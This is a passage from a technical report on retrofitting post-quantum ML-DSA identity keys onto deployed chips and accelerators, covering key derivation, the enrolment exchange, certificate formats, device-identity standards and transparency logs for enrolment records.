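CDI(attest) = KDF( UDS, H( code || configuration || authority || mode || hidden ) )

seed = KDF( CDI(attest), "Key Pair" )

The second formula leaves out a published constant that Pigweed adds. ML-DSA can use the 32-byte result directly as its seed. Nothing has to be kept in storage, but as with other DICE keys, every update gives the chip a new key that no record covers yet. If the company with 400,000 accelerators updated them every three months, it would have to enrol 1.6 million keys a year.

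After the forgery date, the classical key could no longer authenticate these new keys. The old post-quantum key can't easily do so either, because only the old firmware can compute it. An operator could boot the new release, record its public key, then return to the old release and sign the new key with the old one. But the old release couldn't verify that the new key came from the same chip and not from an attacker.

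The practical remedy is a small first layer of firmware that never changes. This layer derives its own ML-DSA key, which the owner enrols once. At each boot, the layer certifies the key of whatever firmware runs next, so later updates need no new enrolment. Pigweed describes such a layer as an extension of the ROM, because changing it would change the secret the certificates depend on. The manufacturer must therefore get this layer right before enrolment, because fixing a bug in it after the forgery date would give the chip an identity that its old record doesn't cover.

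In design D, the firmware sends a message to a separate hardware block or security chip and gets back a signature. No command returns the private key, so malicious firmware could request signatures while it was running but couldn't copy the key and use it elsewhere. Updates to the main firmware don't affect the key.

Few chips built without a post-quantum key are likely to have a hardware block that can sign with one, since circuits for RSA and elliptic curves don't perform the operations ML-DSA needs. A manufacturer might be able to update an attached security chip, or an owner might add a new one to the board. But the new key would identify only the security chip, which someone could move to a board with a counterfeit processor. D is therefore strongest when the signing block is part of the processor the key is meant to identify.

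### A 32-byte seed in place of a private key

ML-DSA key generation begins with the 32-byte seed. The chip hashes it to produce a public matrix A and two secret vectors of small numbers, s₁ and s₂. It then computes

t = A·s₁ + s₂

The public key contains most of t and a short value from which anyone can regenerate A. Recovering s₁ and s₂ from the public key requires solving a hard lattice problem. The same seed always gives the same key pair, so the chip can store the 32-byte seed and discard everything else. For ML-DSA-44, the smallest version, the expanded private key takes 2,560 bytes.

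Reddy and colleagues note that the ML-DSA standard permits this and that the seed can't be computed from the expanded key, so a chip that discards the seed can't recover it. They add that NIST has not defined a single format for private keys, so a module that stores only seeds may be unable to import an expanded key. Enrolment firmware should therefore save the seed from the start.

Using less storage doesn't reduce the memory needed for signing. The digits in a name such as ML-DSA-87 give the dimensions of the matrix, here 8 rows and 7 columns. Each entry is a polynomial with 256 coefficients of four bytes each, or 1 KB. The matrix has 56 entries and the vectors t, s₁ and s₂ have another 23, for a total of 79 KB.

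A chip can work with about 12 KB of memory if it never stores the whole matrix. It computes each entry when needed, multiplies it by the matching part of the vector, adds the result to a running total and discards the entry. Reddy and colleagues call this lazy expansion. It requires more computation, and the chip may have to compute one of its random vectors twice when signing.

Signing time also varies. ML-DSA produces a candidate signature, checks whether it could leak information about the private key, and starts again if it could. The average time is roughly

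T(sign) = T(setup) + n × T(attempt)

where n is the average number of attempts. Reddy and colleagues calculate n as 4.3 for ML-DSA-44, 5.1 for ML-DSA-65 and 3.9 for ML-DSA-87. These figures follow from the algorithm and are the same on any processor. By the same calculation, 16 attempts are enough for 99% of ML-DSA-87 signatures. A verifier that gives up after twice the average signing time would wrongly reject a noticeable share of genuine chips.

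The manufacturer still has to time the setup and a single attempt on the actual chip. Reddy and colleagues recommend reporting both the time for a signature that succeeds on the first attempt and the average over many signatures, because a single measurement could come from an unusually lucky or unlucky run. Enrolment needs only a few signatures per chip, so slow signing mainly limits how often the chip can attest afterwards.

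Regenerating the private key also gives an attacker more to observe. A chip's power use and radio emissions vary slightly with the data it processes, and someone with a probe near the chip may be able to reconstruct a secret from many recordings. Expanding the seed for every signature repeats the same secret calculation. Expanding it once at boot gives the attacker fewer recordings, but keeps the private key in memory longer, where a software bug could expose it. A chip in a guarded data centre might reasonably expand the seed once per boot. A controller in a public place needs code or hardware designed to mask these variations, and protection built for its elliptic-curve circuits won't cover new ML-DSA software.

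### Choosing an algorithm for the life of the chip

NIST allows US federal systems to use ML-DSA, SLH-DSA or LMS. According to Pigweed, CNSA 2.0 accepts only the largest version of ML-DSA for keys of this kind in national security systems. The sizes below are in bytes, with Ed25519, a classical elliptic-curve scheme, included for comparison.

| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Signatures per key |
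|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 | No practical limit |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | No practical limit |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | No practical limit |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | 2^64 |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 64 | 29,792 | 2^64 |
| LMS, as used in Caliptra | 48 | 1,620 | 32,768 |

LMS has the smallest post-quantum signatures in the table, but its limit of 32,768 signatures is a serious problem for a key that has to last. A chip that attested once an hour would reach that limit in less than four years. Each signature also uses up a one-time key, and using the same one-time key twice can let an attacker forge signatures. The chip would therefore have to save its counter before every signature and never return to an old value, even after a power failure or a restored backup.

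SLH-DSA needs no counter, but it is slow. NIST reports that an SLH-DSA-128s signature takes 2.2 million hash calls, or about 0.2 seconds on a 3.1 GHz Intel server processor. A security processor running at 200 MHz would take more than three seconds even if it needed no more clock cycles than the Intel chip. The signature is also large for a small chip, though Reddy and colleagues note that the chip can send it in pieces as it computes them.

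NIST is working on smaller SLH-DSA signatures. *Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited Signature Use Cases* (Moody and Dang, 2026) proposes six versions that allow 2^24 signatures per key, about 16.8 million. A chip could sign once a minute for nearly 32 years before reaching that limit. But the April draft is for signing software, firmware and certificates, and excludes general use. Some of the versions also make signing slower. *An implementation optimization for SP800-230 and different parameter sets* (Fluhrer, 2026) suggests storing some of the upper values of the hash tree beside the private key, so that the signer needn't rebuild the whole tree each time. Storing 256 of these values would take 4 KB at the lowest security level, which is a lot for a chip meant to hold only a short seed.

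For routine attestation, ML-DSA is the most practical of the three. It signs quickly, has no counter to lose and can regenerate its key from a seed with little computation. The highest level, ML-DSA-87, is the best default where the chip has enough memory. The main argument against relying on ML-DSA alone is uncertainty about the security of lattice-based cryptography.

### The lattice results and a second key

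The quantum attack Anthropic published in November 2026 exploits the repeating algebraic structure that makes ML-DSA's module lattices efficient. The attack's running time is roughly n raised to the power log n, where n is the size of each structured component. This grows far more slowly than an exponential, so making the components larger adds much less security than cryptographers had believed.

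ML-DSA keeps n at 256 and reaches higher security levels by using more components, which makes the new attack much harder. The Cryptography Incident Review Group estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against ML-DSA-44. The attacks on 256-bit elliptic curves described earlier need about 2^27 such operations.

Doubts about structured lattices predate this result. In June, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) argued that no expert would now advocate relying on ideal lattices, a simpler relative of module lattices, as the foundation of security. New attacks for ordinary computers also build on OpenAI's October refutation of an assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Smart (2026) used ChatGPT to derive one such attack in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*. The attack relies on a theorem from other preprints, and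 the paper finds no practical size at which it would overtake existing methods.

NIST responded to Anthropic's results by urging organisations to migrate faster, starting with high-risk systems, and cryptographers to revisit their projections, because AI tools for analysing cryptography are improving quickly. Ryan recommended that current users of ML-DSA change nothing for now, because a mistake in a rushed change of keys is a greater risk than the attack. This is sound advice for a web server, whose operator can install another key next year, but an enrolled chip is harder to recover. After the forgery date, its ML-DSA key may be the only one that can authenticate a replacement, and if ML-DSA were then broken without warning, the chip would have no trustworthy key left.

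A second, hash-based key would cover that case. The review group recommends the highest security level that an application can support, and encourages combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. A chip could enrol an ML-DSA-87 key for daily use and an SLH-DSA key that it uses only to prove possession at enrolment and, if necessary, to authorise a replacement years later. SLH-DSA signs slowly, but that hardly matters for a key that signs perhaps three times. It also needs no signature counter, which is an advantage because the chip might leave the key unused for a decade.

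Both keys can come from one stored secret. The firmware would run the key derivation function on it twice, with different labels, to get two independent starting values. As with DICE, breaking one key would not reveal the shared secret. Storing one SLH-DSA-256s signature for each of 400,000 chips would add about 12 GB to the records, which a cloud company could easily handle.

The second key needs firmware space for a second signature program, which a small controller may not have, and more security code means more places for bugs. The key is worth adding to a data-centre accelerator that will stay in service into the 2030s, because the owner can't add it later with the same assurance if both the classical signatures and ML-DSA have failed.

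### A chip designed with a post-quantum identity

Designers who plan for ML-DSA from the start can give a chip a post-quantum identity alongside its classical one. Caliptra, which began in the Open Compute Project, a hardware industry group, is a design that goes inside processors, GPUs, network cards and drives. From version 2.0, each chip has both an elliptic-curve identity and an ML-DSA-87 identity.

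At every full reset, the boot ROM loads the device secret into a key vault, a set of memory slots that software can't read. It derives a manufacturer-level secret from the device secret, then clears the device secret from the vault. It uses the manufacturer-level secret to derive a private elliptic-curve key and, under a different label, a 32-byte ML-DSA seed. To sign with ML-DSA, the ROM gives the hardware the number of the slot that holds the seed, and the hardware expands the seed. This is design D, in which the circuit generates the key from a seed.

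The ROM uses the manufacturer-level keys to sign a certificate for another pair of keys, one for each algorithm, and clears the manufacturer-level keys before any updatable firmware runs. That pair certifies the keys of the first firmware layer, which depend on the layer's measurement. An update therefore changes the keys near the end of the chain, and the ROM signs certificates for the new keys. A retrofitted chip can only approximate this with a frozen layer of firmware, because its ROM can't sign with ML-DSA.

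Caliptra's firmware check also protects against quantum attacks. Each release carries an elliptic-curve signature and a post-quantum signature, either LMS or ML-DSA, and a fuse setting selects which post-quantum scheme the ROM uses.

The owner of a Caliptra chip can also add their own randomness after delivery by programming its two 16-byte fuse slots. The further key pair depends on these values, so a thief who copied the device secret in the factory couldn't compute it. Enrolling a random key under design A or B offers similar protection. But CHIPS Alliance warns that the thief could imitate the chip during registration and submit a false key. The owner therefore needs other evidence that the new key comes from the chip in the rack, such as a direct connection to it.

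### NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips in service

The H100 meets part of the eligibility test, since NVIDIA can update much of its firmware and the chip already derives its attestation key in a similar way to design C. NVIDIA would have to confirm that the small security processor reading the fused device key has at least 12 KB of spare memory and can lock or store a seed. If it doesn't meet both requirements, the GPU's larger system processor might do the ML-DSA arithmetic, but a seed there would be exposed to much more code.

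AMD's server processors derive the key that signs their confidential-computing reports from chip secrets and the security version numbers of their firmware. Intel's provisioning certification keys, which are used to certify its processors' attestations, work similarly. An update therefore changes the key only when it raises a version number. A post-quantum seed derived this way would change too, so the manufacturer would need either a stable key beneath it or a new enrolment after each security fix.

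Many servers also contain a TPM (Trusted Platform Module), a standard security chip that stores keys and signs with them. A TPM whose firmware supports ML-DSA could provide design D, though the key would identify the TPM and not the processor beside it. An older TPM can still store the seed. Pigweed notes that TPMs often have storage that early firmware can read and then lock. The processor's firmware would read the seed at boot, lock the storage and do the signing itself, as in design A but with lockable storage for the seed.

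Before starting, an owner should ask the manufacturer to commit to supplying signed enrolment firmware for that exact model and to preserving the key in every later release. If a release in 2031 erased the storage area by mistake, it could destroy the new identities of a whole fleet when the classical keys could no longer be trusted to enrol replacements.

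## Certifying the new key with the chip's classical key

The chip uses its classical key to sign a statement that names the new post-quantum public key. A program called the enroller checks the statement and passes it on for certification and recording. The owner or the manufacturer can run the enroller, usually on a server that can reach many chips.

### The enrolment exchange

The exchange consists of one request, one response and a test after the next reset. The enroller first sends the chip a fresh 32-byte nonce, the name of the algorithm (here ML-DSA-87) and the number of the classical key that should sign. The enroller stores the nonce with the time and accepts only one answer to it, within a few minutes.

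The enrolment firmware generates the new key pair and puts together a message:

M = label || nonce || device ID || measurements || algorithm || new public key

The label is a fixed phrase that marks the message as an enrolment. The device ID is a hash of the chip's factory certificate, and the measurements cover the firmware running at that moment. The chip signs the message with both keys:

σ(classical) = Sign( classical key, M )

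σ(new) = Sign( new key, M )

The signature made with the new key is the proof of possession. The chip returns the message M, both signatures and its classical certificate chain. On an H100, the device key in its fuses signs only the attestation key's certificate, so the attestation key would sign M. The record would then have to include that certificate to link M to the device key.

| Field | What it prevents |
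|---|---|
| Nonce | Someone replaying an earlier enrolment |
| Label | Someone presenting a signature from another protocol as an enrolment |
| Device ID | Someone moving a new key into another chip's record |
| Measurements | Firmware enrolling a key that it didn't generate or can't protect |
| Algorithm and new public key, under the classical signature | A compromised host swapping in its own key on the way to the enroller |
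| Signature with the new key | A chip claiming another chip's public key, or a damaged one |

The two signatures can't show that the new key is inside the chip. A compromised host could make an ML-DSA key pair, get the chip to sign the public half and produce the proof of possession in software. Both signatures would verify, because a proof of possession shows that somebody holds the private key but not where. The firmware has to prevent this by never signing a key it didn't generate. The measurements are the enroller's evidence that such firmware was running, so the enroller has to trust that the manufacturer wrote that release correctly.

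Because of the same weakness, an ordinary attestation can't stand in for enrolment when the manufacturer won't supply enrolment firmware. The owner could generate a post-quantum key on the host, hash the public key and send the hash to the chip as the attestation nonce. The chip would sign it, and the result would look like a classical signature over the new key. But anyone able to query the chip could do the same with their own key, so the record would show only that somebody had access to the chip that day. The label lets verifiers tell such a report from a real enrolment.

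When the response arrives, the enroller looks up the nonce and checks the classical certificates as it would for an ordinary attestation. It compares the measurements with the list of approved enrolment releases and checks both signatures. It looks for the device ID in the owner's inventory and searches existing records for the same chip or the same new key. If any check fails, the enroller should stop before issuing a certificate, because withdrawing one later means reaching every verifier that might accept it.

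Malware on a server could still pass the challenge to a genuine chip elsewhere and return that chip's valid answer. The record would then describe a chip that isn't in that server. The inventory check catches this if the owner never bought the other chip. If the malware uses another of the owner's chips, the enroller can only detect this through a connection that the server's operating system doesn't control, such as one through the board's management controller.

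If every check passes, the manufacturer or owner can issue a certificate for the new key. The enroller then resets the chip and sends another nonce, which the chip must sign with the new key. If the seed never reached permanent storage, this test reveals the failure while the classical key can still be used to certify a replacement. In a trial group, the owner should repeat the test after an ordinary firmware update.

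### A published format for the response

A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, with contributors from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom, describes a similar exchange. It lets a data-centre operator issue its own certificates for the devices it has bought, but it doesn't deal with quantum computers.

The draft builds on SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a protocol from the industry association DMTF that chips use to exchange certificates and attestations. SPDM 1.3 has a command, GET_CSR, for getting a certificate signing request from a device. The request contains a public key and some details, signed with the matching private key, so it serves as proof of possession. But as the Open Compute Project points out, the request doesn't show which device sent it.

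The draft solves this by putting the signing request inside an attestation token, which the chip signs with an attestation key that already has a certificate. The operator's request contains a 32-byte nonce, the number of the key to certify and the number of the certificate chain that should support the token. The chip copies the nonce into the token and attaches the chain. On a chip with DICE, the certificates in that chain can supply the firmware measurements.

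The token also lists the inputs the chip uses to derive the key. The draft defines labels for fuses the owner programmed, the first changeable firmware, later firmware and a key the owner supplied. An enroller could use these labels to reject a key that would change at the next update. None of the labels describes a random seed in storage, so post-quantum enrolment would need at least one more.

The draft lets devices that can't produce a self-signed request for certain keys fill the signature field with zeros. The attestation key still authenticates the public key, but the request contains no proof of possession. An enroller should be stricter and refuse such a request for a post-quantum key, since a fault in the new signing code might otherwise go unnoticed until the classical key was useless. The draft is also unfinished. For example, its section on how an operator discovers a device's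 keys is blank.

### Who vouches for the new key

The chip's response can itself serve as the certificate. The record then consists of M, the two signatures and the classical chain, and anyone with the manufacturer's root certificate can check it without trusting the enroller. After the forgery date, a forged record would pass the same checks, so a verifier would also need a trustworthy log showing that the record predates the forgery date.

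A forger who recovered a chip's classical key could write a new record that gives that chip a different post-quantum key. The proof of possession would still prevent them from putting a genuine chip's post-quantum key under another device ID, because that would require a signature with the matching private key.

Alternatively, the manufacturer can check the classical evidence and issue an ordinary certificate for the new key under its own post-quantum root. A verifier in 2035 would follow the ML-DSA signatures up to that root and ignore the classical chain. The verifier would not need a log, but it would have to trust that the manufacturer checked the evidence properly and in time, and has kept its issuing key safe ever since. Because the issuer chooses the date in a certificate, a dishonest issuer could certify a counterfeit chip in 2033 and date the certificate 2028.

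The Open Compute Project uses similar reasoning to recommend that operators issue their own device certificates. An operator has to trust the manufacturer's certificates only when it issues its own, so a later compromise of the manufacturer's keys doesn't affect devices already certified. A quantum computer could cause such a compromise by recovering the manufacturer's root key. But it could also recover a classical device key, so the operator's certificate protects against quantum forgery only if it covers a post-quantum key and is itself signed with a post-quantum algorithm.

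| Who vouches for the new key | Whom a verifier must trust after the forgery date | What the verifier can still check |
|---|---|---|
| The chip, with its classical key | Whoever dated the record | The record's date and the new key's signatures |
| The manufacturer | The manufacturer's past checks and its issuing key | The whole post-quantum certificate chain |
| The owner | The owner's past checks and its issuing key | The whole post-quantum certificate chain |

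All three depend on the enrolment firmware and on the factory having certified the right classical key in the first place.

An owner's certificate is enough for a company that checks its own machines, but not for a hospital that rents an H100. The hospital uses attestation partly to protect itself from the chip's owner, who could certify a program imitating a GPU. It therefore needs either NVIDIA's certificate or a dated record that it can trace to NVIDIA's classical root.

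The best arrangement is for the manufacturer to issue certificates for everyday use and for the chips' own signatures to go into dated records. Outsiders could then audit the manufacturer, since a certificate would be suspect if it had no matching record from before classical signatures became forgeable.

The new certificates need a post-quantum root. *Guidance for Migration to Composite, Dual, or PQC Authentication* (Reddy, Wing and Rosomakho, 2025) includes a transitional arrangement that puts a post-quantum intermediate authority under an existing classical root. This is convenient because verifiers already have the root, but a forger who recovered the root key could certify their own intermediate authority. Verifiers should receive the new root certificate well before the forgery date, because it will often arrive in a software update protected only by a classical signature.

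### Certificates that link the old and new keys

For a while a chip will have two identities, and a verifier needs to know that both belong to the same chip. Otherwise an attacker could present one chip's classical certificate with another chip's post-quantum certificate. Several certificate formats can link the two identities. *Applied Post Quantum Cryptography* (Ricchizzi, Schwinne and Pelzl, 2025) compares most of them for industrial devices.

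| Format | Where the post-quantum key goes | Change to the classical certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Dual (parallel) | In a separate certificate | None |
| Related | In a separate certificate with a field that identifies the classical one | None |
| Catalyst | In extra fields of the classical certificate | Manufacturer must reissue it |
| Composite | In one combined key, with one combined signature | A new certificate replaces it |
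| Chameleon | In a description from which software can rebuild a second certificate | Manufacturer must reissue it |

The related format best suits a chip already in service. The chip's factory certificate stays unchanged, so old verifiers continue to work, and the new certificate points back to it. However, the link is the issuer's statement and contains no evidence from the chip, so the record should also keep the chip's two enrolment signatures.

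A composite certificate's signature is valid only if its classical and post-quantum parts both verify, so it remains secure if someone finds a flaw in ML-DSA while the classical algorithm still holds. After the forgery date, the classical part no longer adds protection, but a second, hash-based key would still work.

Composite certificates also require both ends to support the same pair of algorithms. Reddy and colleagues give ML-DSA-44 with the curve P-256 as an example, and warn that disagreements over permitted pairs can make connections fail. Operators would also have to migrate again later, from composite certificates to purely post-quantum ones, which is a serious drawback for a chip that its owner can rarely reach.

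Software support also favours separate certificates. Ricchizzi and colleagues found that version 3.5 of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic toolkit, could handle ML-DSA but could not create composite or Catalyst certificates. They wrote a tool that creates both, using provisional identifiers because no composite algorithm had an official one as of April 2025.

None of these formats protects a verifier that still accepts classical certificates alone, since a forger would leave out the post-quantum part. Reddy and colleagues note that an organisation that controls both ends can enforce a policy change centrally, whereas suddenly refusing such certificates on the open web would cause widespread failures. A cloud company could set a date for its own verifiers to stop accepting them, but would need its customers' agreement to change theirs.

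### Device-identity standards in 2026

Standards bodies are adding support for post-quantum keys to the main device-identity standards. Most of this work is for new devices, but it also determines which certificates and messages an enrolled chip can use without special software.

IEEE 802.1AR defines device identities for network equipment and distinguishes the identity a manufacturer installs from those an owner adds later. The standard recognised only RSA and elliptic-curve keys when Fedorkow, Micciche and colleagues (2025) proposed adding all three versions of ML-DSA in *Proposed Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Amendment to 802.1AR-2018*. They rejected LMS for its limited number of signatures and SLH-DSA for what they called substantially larger keys, though its signatures, not its keys, are large.

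The change mainly adds identifiers for the new algorithm, and it has moved quickly. According to IEEE 802.1's *P802.1AReg Support for ML-DSA*, the project was approved on 10 December 2025 and had a first draft the next day. Many governments may require post-quantum device identities in their purchases from as early as January 2027, according to the same page. By summer 2026 the draft had reached a repeat ballot (IEEE 802.1, *July 2026 Plenary Session*, 2026). On 15 July the working group's chair asked for permission to send draft 2.1 to RevCom, the committee that reviews finished standards (Parsons (2026), in *LMSC Consent Agenda 17 July 2026*).

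SPDM is further along. DMTF published version 1.4.0 of its *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* on 15 May 2025. This version supports ML-DSA and SLH-DSA signatures, according to DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview* (2025). DMTF's *SPDM WG Plan of Support for Post Quantum Crypto (PQC) in SPDM* (2024) had already listed the drafts for composite, paired and related certificates as references. In February 2026 the SPDM specifications became an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). A chip with an older version could probably still enrol a new key, because the Open Compute Project's format carries the key as data inside a custom command. The chip would need version 1.4 to attest with that key through SPDM's standard commands.

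Trusted Computing Group's *New spec implements PQC measures to mitigate quantum attacks* (2026) announced a new version of the TPM 2.0 specification in March. The new version adds ML-DSA for attestation keys and ML-KEM for endorsement keys, the keys that TPM makers certify. A companion document, Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile (PTP) Specification*, sets out which ML-KEM certificates a TPM must have and enlarges the data channel to fit the new keys.

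ML-KEM establishes shared secrets and can't sign, so an ML-KEM endorsement key can't sign an attestation key. Instead, the enroller encrypts a secret to the endorsement key, and the TPM releases it only if the attestation key is in the same TPM. This convinces the enroller but leaves no signature for anyone else to check, so the enroller has to issue a certificate. Many deployed TPMs have RSA endorsement keys that can't sign either. An owner who wants a lasting classical signature from such a TPM can sign the new key with an attestation key that already has a certificate.

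Trusted Computing Group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (August 2026) defined two terms for buyers. A "PQC-ready" TPM meets version 1.07 of the companion document, and a "PQC-upgradable" one can meet it after a secure update in the field. The update process must resist quantum attack, so a TPM that checks updates only with an RSA signature doesn't qualify as upgradable, although its maker could still update and enrol it before the forgery date. The certification programme wasn't yet available, so buyers had to rely on manufacturers' claims.

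### A similar scheme for blockchain accounts

The closest published analogue to the whole procedure concerns cryptocurrency accounts and comes from Marsh, Landers and colleagues (2026), in *Sei Giga*, the design of a blockchain by the company Sei Labs. The owner of a blockchain account authorises payments with a classical signature, so anyone who can forge that signature can take the money. The scheme binds a post-quantum key to each existing account before a cutoff, at a block number H(Q) that the blockchain's governance sets. Until then, the holder of account a can register

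Π[a] = ( algorithm, new public key, migration nonce, activation height )

and sign the registration with the account's classical key. The activation height is an optional block number, no later than the cutoff. The blockchain may also demand a proof of possession, so that nobody can bind an account to an unusable key or to somebody else's.

From block H(Q) onwards, the software looks up the account in the table of registered keys and checks a post-quantum signature on each payment. Payments from accounts with no entry are invalid. Nobody can open a new account with a classical key after the cutoff, because an attacker could do the same. Marsh and colleagues accept this loss to keep existing accounts usable. They describe the scheme as a temporary emergency measure because it is too slow for the volume of payments they want to handle. The slowness matters little for chips, which attest far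 less often.

On the blockchain, whoever holds a private key controls the account, wherever the key is stored, and a paper backup is a sensible precaution. A chip's key has to stay in the chip, so chip enrolment must include firmware measurements and a proof of possession, neither of which the blockchain scheme requires.

An account holder can also register without anyone's help, whereas a chip's owner needs firmware from the manufacturer. Every participant in the blockchain applies the same cutoff and sees registrations in the same order, but the many independent verifiers of chips may adopt different cutoffs and have seen different records.

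A chip registry could adopt the ban on latecomers by refusing, after a chosen date, to enrol any chip for the first time on classical evidence alone. As with the blockchain, the cutoff would have to come before the forgery date to help, and a secret break could make the cutoff too late. The ban wouldn't exclude new chips, because factories could give them post-quantum identities from the start.

### The size of one record

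The post-quantum public key and signature make up nearly all of an enrolment record. The sizes below assume ML-DSA-87, a classical signature on the curve P-384, and 48-byte SHA-384 hashes for the device ID and the measurements.

| Item | Bytes |
|---|---|
| New public key | 2,592 |
| Proof of possession | 4,627 |
| Classical signature | 96 |
| Nonce | 32 |
| Device ID | 48 |
| Hash of the measurements | 48 |
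| Total | 7,443 |

The label and algorithm name add a few dozen bytes. A self-contained record must also include the chip's classical certificates. The sample P-384 certificate in the Open Compute Project's draft is 598 bytes. An H100 has two certificates of its own, one for the device key and one for the attestation key, and shares the other three with other chips. Two certificates of the sample's size would bring the record to 8,639 bytes, or about 3.5 GB for 400,000 chips.

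If the manufacturer also issues a certificate for each new key, each certificate would be about 7,600 bytes, based on replacing the sample's key and signature with ML-DSA-87 ones. This raises the total to about 16 KB per chip and 6.5 GB for the fleet. A backup SLH-DSA-256s key with its own proof of possession adds another 30 KB per chip, bringing the fleet's total to about 18 GB, which would fit on one memory card.

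Space on the chip is scarcer. The Open Compute Project expects a device to keep a copy of its certificate from each issuer and send it with every attestation. A post-quantum certificate would take nearly 13 times as much space as the sample. If the chip lacks room for it, the owner can keep the certificate and pass it to verifiers. The draft's response message should have room for both new keys, their signatures and the classical chain, since its two-byte length field allows up to 65,535 bytes.

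### Duplicate and fraudulent enrolments

Some faults and frauds show up only when the enroller compares records from many chips. A duplicate or an unexpected value often has an innocent explanation, but the owner has to determine the cause while the classical keys can still be trusted.

| Warning sign | Possible innocent cause | What the owner should do |
|---|---|---|
| Two new keys for one chip | The chip lost its first seed | Challenge the chip over a direct connection |
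| One new key for two chips | None if the seeds are random | Refuse both and examine the firmware |
| Too many chips behind one host | A server forwards messages for others | Compare the device IDs with the inventory |
| Unexpected measurements | The chip missed an update or has debugging enabled | Install the approved release and try again |
| A classical key known to be compromised | None | Refuse it and inspect or replace the chip |

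If two new keys are registered for the same chip, the owner should suspend both records and send the chip a new nonce through a connection that the host can't alter. The chip can sign only with the key it holds, so its signature shows which record is genuine. Keeping the first key registered is a poor rule, because someone who could already forge classical signatures would probably choose a chip that its owner had not yet enrolled and register a key for it first. The genuine chip's enrolment would then look like the duplicate.

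Such a conflict could also be the first sign of a break. If the chip has never lost a key and somebody else has produced a valid classical signature in its name, either its classical key has leaked or someone can forge signatures. Conflicts on several unrelated chips would suggest forgery or a compromised manufacturer key. The owner should then stop enrolling that product line and alert the manufacturer. A careful forger would avoid conflicts by inventing chips, so the owner should also refuse any device ID that isn't in its inventory.

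Finding the same new key on two chips points to a fault in how they generate seeds, or to someone copying a seed. A fleet of 400,000 chips contains about 80 billion pairs. If a faulty generator could produce only 2^32 different seeds, about 19 of those pairs would match. With 2^48 possible seeds, which an attacker could still search, the chance of even one match is about 1 in 3,500. Comparing keys therefore catches only severe faults, so the manufacturer also has to test the generator itself.

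A server with eight accelerators should enrol eight device IDs, and the same eight if it tries again. If it enrols 500, it may be forwarding challenges to chips elsewhere or running software that uses stolen keys to imitate chips. The enroller should count distinct device IDs rather than attempts, because a machine that crashes repeatedly may make dozens of legitimate attempts.

Enrolment can't secure a chip whose classical key has already leaked, because anyone with a copy can sign an enrolment just as the chip would. The enroller should check the manufacturer's revocation list both when it sends the nonce and when it issues the certificate. The registry also needs a way to revoke new keys, because a firmware update alone doesn't permanently disable a compromised key. The Open Compute Project warns that a certificate for a key derived from firmware stops working when the firmware changes,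 but works again if someone restores the old version.

Before the rollout, the owner should test the enroller with bad responses, including yesterday's response, one with a different public key, one from a chip with debugging enabled, and one that pairs a chip's device ID with another chip's proof of possession. The enroller should reject each for the right reason. If it rejects yesterday's response only because the connection timed out, for example, the nonce check may not be working.

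## Recording enrolled keys in registries and transparency logs

The chip's two signatures show which key it enrolled, but not when. Someone who forges a chip's classical signature in 2033 can backdate the new record to 2028. Putting the date inside the signed message doesn't help, because the forger signs that too. The date has to come from a source that doesn't depend on classical signatures.

Kao (2025), in *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems*, calls the general threat "harvest-now, forge-later", in which an attacker copies signed audit records today and waits until it becomes possible to forge new ones or alter the old. In court, other evidence can expose a backdated document. Hansen (2026), in *Plans for Post-Quantum Cryptography in GnuPG*, dismissed the example of a forged contract presented as 25 years old, because the victim's lawyers would point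 out that nothing else from the period mentions it and would ask to examine the other side's computers. A program that decides within a second whether to release patient records can't search archives, so somebody has to prepare the historical evidence in advance, in a form that software can check.

A timestamp authority is the simplest source of such evidence. It receives the hash of a document, adds the time and signs both. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Header Parameter for Timestamp Tokens* standardised a way to attach these timestamps to messages in COSE, a compact format for signed data. If the authority signs with RSA or elliptic curves, a forger can backdate its timestamps as easily as the records. An authority with post-quantum signatures could still lie about the time, and nobody else would have the evidence to contradict it. A transparency log reduces this risk because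 many outsiders can keep a short hash that covers every record.

### A Merkle tree of four records

An operator could date a batch of records by hashing them all together and publishing the result, but a verifier would then need the whole batch to check one record. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records in pairs. The version below is from *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), which describes public logs of website certificates and notes that the mechanism would work for any kind of data.

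Take four enrolment records, R0 to R3. The log first hashes each one:

a = H( 0 || R0 )

b = H( 0 || R1 )

c = H( 0 || R2 )

d = H( 0 || R3 )

It then hashes these values in pairs until only one is left, the root:

g = H( 1 || a || b )

h = H( 1 || c || d )

root = H( 1 || g || h )

The leading 0 or 1 is a single byte that distinguishes the hash of a record from the hash of two other hashes. Without it, someone could pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

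To show that R2 is in the tree, the log supplies an inclusion proof, here d and g. The verifier hashes R2 to get c, combines c with d to get h, and combines g with h to get the root. It doesn't need the other three records. If the computed root matches one the verifier already trusts, R2 is in the tree exactly as the log recorded it. Changing one bit of R2 would change c, h and the root.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only added entries since an earlier date. When the log held only the first three records, its root was

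old root = H( 1 || g || c )

In the four-record tree, the log supplies c, d and g. The verifier computes the old root from g and c, and the new root from g and H( 1 || c || d ). If both match, the first three records are the same in both trees. An operator who secretly replaced R1 would have a different g and could not produce the old root.

### One million chips

Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, so 20 levels are enough for 2^20, or 1,048,576, records. An inclusion proof for one of a million chips contains up to 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with 32-byte SHA-256 hashes. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash, for a total of 672 bytes. A billion chips would need only 30 levels and up to 960 bytes per inclusion proof.

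The records take up far more space than the tree.

| Stored for one million chips | Size |
|---|---|
| Enrolment records, with each chip's own classical certificates | 8.6 GB |
| Manufacturer's new certificates, if it issues them | 7.6 GB |
| Backup SLH-DSA-256s keys with proofs of possession | 30 GB |
| All the hashes in the tree | 64 MB |

The total is about 46 GB, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. The small size helps security as well as cost, because universities, customers and competitors can all afford to keep a full copy.

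### What a log entry establishes

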